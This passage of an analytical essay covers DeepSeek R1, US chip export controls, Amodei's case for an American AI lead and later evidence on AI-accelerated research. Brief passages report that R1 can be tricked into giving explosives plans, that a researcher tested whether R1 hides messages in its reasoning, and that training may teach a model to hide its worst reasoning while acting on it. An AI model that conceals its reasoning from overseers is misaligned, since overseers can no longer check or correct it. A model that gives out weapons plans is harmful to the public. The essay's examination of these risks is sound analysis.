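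Heim and Huang also thought it was easier to hold back a whole industry than to stop one training run. AI companies typically used 60–80% of their compute to run models for users, and they needed the same chips to generate training data. This made the H20 an obvious gap in the restrictions, since it was well suited to generating text, and reinforcement learning like R1's generates a lot of it. Amodei wanted the H20 banned too.

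Amodei defended the controls by arguing that they were meant to keep millions of chips out of China, not a few tens of thousands. He thought a developer would need millions to build AI smarter than almost all people. Smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade, he argued, but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion, and a million chips would be hard to move physically. He took DeepSeek's reported mix of H100s, H800s and H20s as evidence that the controls were having an effect, because without them the company would have had only H100s.

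The mix of chips is weak evidence, however. If an H800 was nearly as good as an H100 for DeepSeek's purposes, having to buy H800s did little to hold the company back. Amodei also wrote that DeepSeek was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies, which is hard to reconcile with Liang's complaint that chips were the problem. They can both be right if DeepSeek had enough chips for V3 and R1 but not for what it wanted to do next. In that case R1 is very weak evidence about the controls either way, and Amodei's claim would be tested later, with much larger clusters.

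### The safety of publishing weights

DeepSeek said it aimed to build AGI and publish it, and Mowshowitz could find no plan for making this end well. When OpenAI researcher Stephen McAleer asked whether DeepSeek had any safety researchers, many people replied, some abusively, that openness was the safety plan. Mowshowitz saw one small positive sign in DeepSeek's signing of Chinese safety commitments, though he considered them symbolic.

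In the revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper, DeepSeek rates the model's own protections as moderate, about level with GPT-4o's in May 2024, and better when combined with a "risk control system". That system is separate from the weights, so anyone who downloads R1 can leave it out. DeepSeek also acknowledges that users can trick the model into giving plans for making explosives and that stronger reasoning makes the plans more workable. Amodei discussed how readily R1 produces information about bioweapons in an interview with the podcast ChinaTalk.

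Nobody can take back published weights, so the remaining options all apply after release. A government could ban companies from hosting a particular model. Mowshowitz thought this would greatly reduce its use but would not stop determined people, and he did not want it done to R1. The other proposal he discussed in *On DeepSeek's r1* was for well-meaning people to protect everyone else by having much better AI or much more compute than the attackers. He doubted that they could keep such a lead indefinitely. But anyone relying on this defence has reason to care more about who holds the chips once powerful models are freely available.

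Publication also helped safety researchers. R1 was the strongest model whose whole chain of thought they could read and whose weights they could run themselves. Lintz thought this helped both alignment research and criminals. A researcher who posts as Janus found reasoning that looked scheming or paranoid, and began testing whether R1 hid messages in it. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the reasoning. As he understood it, DeepSeek had scored the final output and required little of the chain of thought beyond coherence, so training had not discouraged reasoning that looked bad.

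According to the revised paper, DeepSeek's reward for helpfulness applied only to the final answer, but its reward for harmlessness also covered the chain of thought. Training therefore put some pressure on R1's chain of thought to look safe, and a model trained this way may learn to leave its worst reasoning out of the text while still acting on it. Hoogland also pointed out that the reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered performance, so a developer that cared only about scores would have a reason to let the chain of thought become unreadable.

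### The controls since January 2025

In April 2025 the US government required Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20 to China, which halted sales. It reversed itself in July, promising to grant licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%, and the Commerce Department published rules for these licences in January 2026. The H200 has over six times the arithmetic power of an H20. It is a version of the H100, which the US barred from sale to China in 2022, with more and faster memory.

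Hoogland's prediction that capabilities would spread has held up well. By December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the best public American ones. Lintz had put China 3–12 months behind in January 2025, so the visible gap had not clearly widened. Good models had also become very cheap to use. In a mid-2026 chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs about 3 cents per task, while the models that score higher cost 40 cents to $3. But comparing public models understates the American lead. Heim and Huang had warned that American companies keep their best work private, and the leading ones still had stronger unreleased models in late 2026.

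Amodei's claim was about millions of chips, and it depended on China being unable to make enough good chips of its own. He considered Huawei's Ascend chips, the best Chinese ones, substantially less capable than Nvidia's, and thought China might not be able to produce enough of them to meet demand. The spread of cheap, capable models does not show whether he was right, because a developer could build one with a couple of thousand chips, as DeepSeek had already done with V3.

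This evidence does not clearly test either position. Those who expected the controls to limit China in 2025 and 2026 assumed that the US government would keep closing gaps in them, but it instead offered to allow sales of the H200. Supporters of the controls can therefore blame weak rules if Chinese models stayed close to American ones. A Chinese shortage of compute would not prove that the rules on chip sales had caused it, because there are other possible causes. Chinese officials steered buyers away from the H20, and Hammond thought the separate controls on chipmaking equipment had set back SMIC, a leading Chinese chipmaker.

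Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies have. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At that rate smugglers would move about $4 billion a year, more than the amount Amodei thought easy to hide but less than the $10 billion he thought would be hard to hide. When Heim and Huang wrote, the controls also did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips from foreign cloud providers, so even a full count of the chips in China would not have shown how much compute Chinese developers could use.

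## Amodei's essay and the argument over racing China

Amodei used his cost figures and his defence of the chip rules to support his claim that China's supply of advanced chips would decide whether one side or two had the most powerful AI. He also argued that the United States and its allies should try to be the only side with it. Most objections on LessWrong were more about that aim and the steps leading to it than about the export controls.

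### The steps of the argument

Amodei reasoned as follows.

1. Companies will keep putting their savings from cheaper training into smarter models until they have AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things.
2. Such AI will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. It will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. DeepSeek's roughly on-trend results do not change this.
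3. Several American companies will certainly have that many chips. Chinese companies may or may not, and well-enforced export controls are the only thing that can stop them.
4. If China gets the chips, the world will be "bipolar", with powerful AI in both countries. Equal AI would not mean equal power, because China could direct more talent and money to military uses and already has a large industrial base.
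5. If China does not get them, the world will be "unipolar", at least for a time. AI can eventually help to build smarter AI, so the US and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

Amodei hedged the last step much more than the others. He thought it unclear whether a unipolar world would last, and claimed only "at least the possibility" of a durable advantage. But the argument depends heavily on this step, since without it the controls may only cause a delay. He was describing recursive self-improvement, although he did not use the term.

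He also argued that R1 was a poor guide to what would happen next. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and several companies could afford that. He expected this to "rapidly cease to be true" once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions or billions.

Amodei wrote in a footnote that the aim was only to keep authoritarian governments from gaining military dominance. He wanted everyone, including people in China, to benefit from AI in science and medicine. He did not regard DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, but he worried about the government they answered to. The essay does not explain how to share a model's benefits while withholding its military uses, which would be difficult with a model that can do almost anything.

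### Stealing the models

Stein-Perlman posted the essay to LessWrong and noted one thing that seemed wrong to him. He wrote that if such models appeared in 2026–2027, China and several others could "by default" steal the first of them almost immediately. A trained model is a set of files, so a country without the chips to train one could still copy it.

A day earlier, in *The Game Board has been Flipped*, Lintz had also assumed that the US was unlikely to stop China or Russia from stealing model weights anytime soon, because good enough security was expensive and partly beyond existing technology. He advised readers to discount any plan that needed five years or more of security work.

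One reply to Stein-Perlman gave a very charitable reading of Amodei, in which China probably would not have enough compute to compete even if it stole the models. Amodei had described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and a thief with few chips could run only a small number of these geniuses. One of Hoogland's critics had made a similar argument about published weights.

Lintz's post partly supports this reply. Reasoning models need more compute for each answer, so he expected the first company with AGI to run the equivalent of tens or hundreds of thousands of top researchers at once, instead of millions. A country with far fewer chips would be able to run even fewer. He added that DeepSeek's efficiency might weaken this effect.

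The reply preserves the case for export controls but not the unipolar world Amodei described, in which "only the US and its allies have these models", because China would have them too and would merely run fewer copies. Amodei called the controls the most important factor in determining which of his two worlds would come about, yet his essay never mentions the security of American models, which mattered about as much as chips if Stein-Perlman was right.

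### The charge that Amodei wanted a race

Mowshowitz supported the export controls and thought it would be a major mistake not to enforce them. But he read the essay as a call for America to race to AGI and then use recursive self-improvement to gain a decisive advantage over China, though he acknowledged that Amodei used slightly different words. He called this jingoism, and found it especially disappointing from a company founded to keep people safe. He still credited Anthropic for its engineers' culture of safety, the safety research it funded and its apparent decision to hold back its own reasoning model.

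The charge is partly fair. Amodei's proposed policies would slow China down without speeding up American companies. A longer lead could give those companies time to be careful, but Amodei did not suggest using it that way. He wrote that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China", and in his preferred outcome they use AI to build smarter AI and stay ahead.

Mowshowitz also doubted there would be only two powers. He thought several American companies, or a mix of American and Chinese ones, might have such AI. He saw no reason to assume that the companies would act together or obey their government, or that they would not come to control it. So even if the US led, it would be unclear who in the US was in charge.

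Mowshowitz had worried about a race before the essay appeared. On 27 January, the day of the crash, he wrote that the talk of China winning had "very strong Missile Gap vibes". The missile gap was the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles, and it helped to justify an American build-up. Mowshowitz feared that the government would respond to DeepSeek with a full race to AGI in which people gave up every costly attempt to make it safe. He did not expect it to drop the chip controls.

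Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to ban AI technology imports from China and exports to it, along with American research and investment there. Mowshowitz asked how imports and exports could both be a problem, and pointed out that DeepSeek was giving Americans a good model for free.

He conceded that racing might be reasonable in one situation, where DeepSeek had a clear path to AGI and meant to publish it, and nobody could stop it or make a deal. His disagreement with Amodei therefore depended in large part on whether a deal was possible, and Amodei's essay does not consider one.

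Nathan Labenz, who hosts a podcast about AI, noticed that the essay also omits the words "safe", "safety" and "alignment". He counted 24 uses of "control", all about export controls. He found this strange coming from the head of "an AI safety and research company".

A word count is weak evidence of what Amodei cared about, because the essay was about trade policy. But Labenz had found a missing premise: a lead in AI helps the United States only if American companies can control what they build. If they cannot, using AI to build smarter AI would bring the danger closer, no matter which country was ahead. The many LessWrong users who doubted that AI could be controlled had reason to see this as the biggest gap in the argument.

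### Lintz and the case for an agreement

Amodei wanted to protect a large American lead, but Lintz doubted that there was one. He had last heard that the US was about two years ahead, but now estimated 3–12 months. He concluded that the US could no longer plan to use its lead to gain a decisive advantage, as some people wanted, or to slow down and work on safety before China caught up, as others wanted. A few months is very little time for either plan, and a theft could eliminate the lead.

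Lintz did not know whether China would overtake the US if American companies slowed down, or would remain a fast follower, reproducing the leader's results soon afterwards. If China could only follow, the US would lose little by slowing down. But he doubted that anyone would ever be sure enough of this to convince decision-makers.

If the US could not win the race alone and would not slow down unilaterally, the remaining option was an international agreement. Lintz suspected that one was "far more important than we'd thought", but he was not sure whether recent events had made one more or less likely. He thought Trump might be better placed than other presidents to negotiate a binding treaty with China, just as Richard Nixon's anti-communist record had protected him when he went to Beijing in 1972. He was unsure whether Trump would want to, and he thought agreements designed without Trump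 in mind had become less likely to work.

His readers argued about who could make such an agreement. One proposed that the leading companies promise to share the first AI capable of self-improvement and spend 12 months using it for alignment research before letting it improve itself. Another objected that this relied on the companies that had done most to create the danger. The first answered that the nuclear powers had also been the main danger in the Cold War, and were still the ones who needed to cooperate.

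The objector thought the comparison failed because nobody could overrule the nuclear powers, whereas American and British voters could push their governments to shut the companies down. China and Russia might then stop too, since their leaders mainly feared rebellion and AI could help rebels. The objector saw only "a tiny shred of hope" in this plan, which depended on a guess about what China's government wanted.

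### Whether China was racing

*Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a 2025 LessWrong post, accused the forum of misjudging China. It collected old statements that dismissed China as a competitor, and complained that people who had called for a pause in AI development on that basis were not admitting their mistake. One person had written that China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete to build AGI. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, had said on a podcast that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries".

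Leahy replied that he had said this two years earlier, when only American companies were driving the race. He had wanted to prevent a race, and others had since joined it. He compared himself to someone who said in 2006 that there was no recession and was blamed for it in 2008. That is a reasonable defence of the remark as a description of its time, but a weaker one for anyone who used such remarks to argue for a pause, because a pause would have to last and China became a serious competitor within two years.

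Lovely, whom the post also quoted, had a better defence. He had been criticising a 793-page report by a US congressional commission, after a commission member told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Lovely found that the report mentioned AGI only where it recommended that the US race to build it, and gave no evidence that China was racing. He had also written at the time that he was not ruling out that China was racing.

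After R1, he still did not think that "China" was racing to AGI, and he said the same of the United States. Some American companies were racing, with some government support, but this was far from a state project like the Manhattan Project. He accepted that DeepSeek had made the Chinese Communist Party more interested in AGI.

The post's author pressed Lovely to say what would change his mind. Lovely suggested a dramatic step, such as the government concentrating large amounts of compute in projects it owned or contracted. He gave an example from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which a single Chinese collective uses almost half of the country's AI compute. The post's author thought this put too much weight on the word "racing", since China had caught up whether or not it had a central plan.

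They were arguing about different claims. After R1, nobody could fairly say that China lacked the resources to compete, and DeepSeek openly wanted to build AGI, but the government's aims are a separate question. The author pointed to its long-standing goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Mowshowitz noted in late January that the Bank of China had announced $137 billion in AI investment. Both are good evidence that the state wanted a strong AI industry.

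They are much weaker evidence that China wanted AGI. One commenter asked for signs that China was trying to build AGI, and not just useful AI that kept up with the West. The author answered that Chinese models were open and as good as American ones, which is little evidence of the government's intentions. Mowshowitz expected the party to turn against DeepSeek's plan to publish AGI, because the party wanted to stay in control and could not control a model that anyone could run.

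This distinction matters more for Lintz's position than for Amodei's. China could become the rival that Amodei feared if its companies built strong models and the state then used them, but an agreement would require the government to accept limits. Another commenter noted that DeepSeek's success did not show that China would refuse to slow down if the West did.

### The premises in 2026

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, restates much of Amodei's argument with later evidence. Anthropic wrote that the "country of geniuses" might be close, and expected transformative AI to have arrived by 2028. It therefore did not believe that such AI existed yet, but more than a year and a half remained in the period Amodei had named.

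The paper put American models "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones. Amodei had expected the difference in computing power to grow, and Anthropic believed it was growing. It cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But Chinese developers had stayed close, so R1 was a better guide to the following year than Amodei had expected.

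Anthropic attributed this to smuggled chips, foreign data centres and the distillation of American models, as well as to the talent of Chinese researchers. It thought closing these routes could secure a lead of 12–24 months. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict and did not estimate how much each route had contributed, so the larger lead is more a hope than a forecast. The situation it described in May 2026 was closer to Amodei's bipolar world. The paper also reports that the Chinese military was using DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, which fits Amodei's concern about military uses.

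Some passages address the complaints of 2025. Anthropic now objected to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line where one side wins for good. It warned that a close contest would pressure companies in both countries to release models without proper safety measures. It also supported talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thought these would go best if the US had a large lead. Lintz had thought an agreement was needed because the US was unlikely to have such a lead. A country that is far behind may be more willing to negotiate, but it also has more reason to suspect that the terms will keep it behind.

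There is now some evidence for the step in Amodei's argument that he hedged most, that a temporary lead could become a lasting one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research with access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), which summarizes the findings, says METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis, and it fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other companies' models.

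METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the risk estimate.

A simple calculation shows what a speed-up like this could do to a lead. Suppose that the leader is six months ahead and speeds up, while the follower continues at the old pace. After a year:

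lead in months = 6 + 12 × (speed-up − 1)

If AI speeds up only the leader's research, a twofold speed-up turns a six-month lead into 18 months, and a 1.4-fold speed-up turns it into about 11. Amodei had this effect in mind. But if AI doubles the speed of both sides, the follower needs only three months to cover six months of progress, so the lead shrinks. Anthropic itself wrote that Chinese developers use American models to speed up their research. METR's assessment concerned one American company, so it supports the claim that AI can accelerate AI research but does not show that an American lead would last.

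By then Anthropic was treating the same process as a reason for caution. The company wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. It said this could lead to a system able to design its own successor, though that had not happened yet. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if it did. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Amodei called on the industry in September 2026 to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

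Amodei had only partly come round to his critics' view. Anthropic was now discussing the risk that Labenz had found missing, but it still warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if "the least cautious actors" caught up. A LessWrong reader took this to mean that the company would race ahead without knowing how to solve alignment, and asked which less cautious actors it had in mind.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, later backed the kind of agreement that Lintz wanted. On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he wanted a deal in 2027 through the G20, whose members include the United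 States and China. In the same article, Britain's AI Security Institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. This supports Labenz's point that nobody can take control for granted.

Burnham's proposal is much less than a treaty between the United States and China. A shared principle of human control would not by itself limit how fast either country built AI, and a British proposal is little evidence of what either would accept. Lintz's doubt that an agreement had become more likely was still justified almost two years later.
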